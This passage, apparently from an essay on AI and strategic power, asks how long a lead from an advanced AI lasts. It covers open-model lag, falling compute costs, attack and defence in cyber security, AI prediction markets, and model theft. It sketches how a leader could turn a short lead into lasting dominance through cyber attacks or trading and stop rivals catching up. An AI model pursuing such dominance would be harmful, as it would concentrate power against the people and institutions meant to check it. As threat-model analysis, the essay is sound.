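Strategic power also depends on what everyone else can do. An AI that would have overwhelmed the world's defences in 2020 might today face defenders with an AI almost as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems at forecasting.

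Whether a four-month lead matters depends on how quickly the leader can use it. Suppose one company has an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and its rivals get the same AI four months later. The battery project takes the leader two years, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments, and the rivals finish four months later. But if a plan takes three weeks and needs only computers, the leader can complete it more than three months before any rival can start. Cyber attacks and financial trading are therefore more likely than new physical weapons to turn a short lead into a lasting one. Even then, the leader would have to use its success to stop the others from catching up.

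Falling costs also spread capabilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall to a quarter of their previous level each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They make an exception for contests, where last year's model may lose to this year's. In cyber defence, for example, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it.

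An attacker and a defender with equally capable AI are not necessarily evenly matched. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. A defender can install the patches, while an attacker with a similar system can look for machines without them. The attacker may need only one flaw, and a defender who fixes 99 per cent of a thousand still leaves ten.

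The value of an advantage depends on rivals in peaceful competition too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, who says hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving ordinary investors little chance to profit. Each system would then bet mostly against other AIs, so it would need an advantage over them rather than over people. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

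A lead in speed is probably the easiest to copy, because rivals can buy or build similar hardware. Governments can try to prevent this by restricting chip sales. Opponents can also make speed less useful by forcing the leader to wait. If a merger needs a court's approval, a company that drafts its arguments in a minute still has to wait for the judge. Once a fast thinker has worked out its best plan, more thinking time helps little until something changes.

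Rivals can catch up on data by buying, stealing or collecting the same information. The forecasting start-up Mantic gives its AI data from behind paywalls, and a competitor could pay for much of the same data. Private conversations are harder to get, but people can encrypt some of them so that no outsider can read them. Many records also lose value with age. A five-year-old profile of a general may list a job, friends and opinions that he no longer has, whereas a discovery about how a material behaves stays useful.

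A lead in quality of thinking may last longest if it comes from a method that nobody else knows. Rivals might still copy part of it by training their models on the leader's answers, as one network learned to play grandmaster-level chess from Stockfish's evaluations. Opponents can deny the better thinker money, laboratories or access to networks, but it is more likely to find a way around such obstacles. It is also hard to outlast, because it can adapt when circumstances change. The lead matters least in fields where people are already close to the best possible result, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they are in forecasting elections.

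Stealing a model could end several of its developer's leads at once. Anyone who copies the model's parameters gets everything it learned in training, including whatever judgement it has, although they still need the hardware to run it quickly and in large numbers. Because models are easy to copy, a developer can run a million AIs, but its lead is also much easier to lose than one that depends on a brilliant human strategist, whom a rival can't copy.
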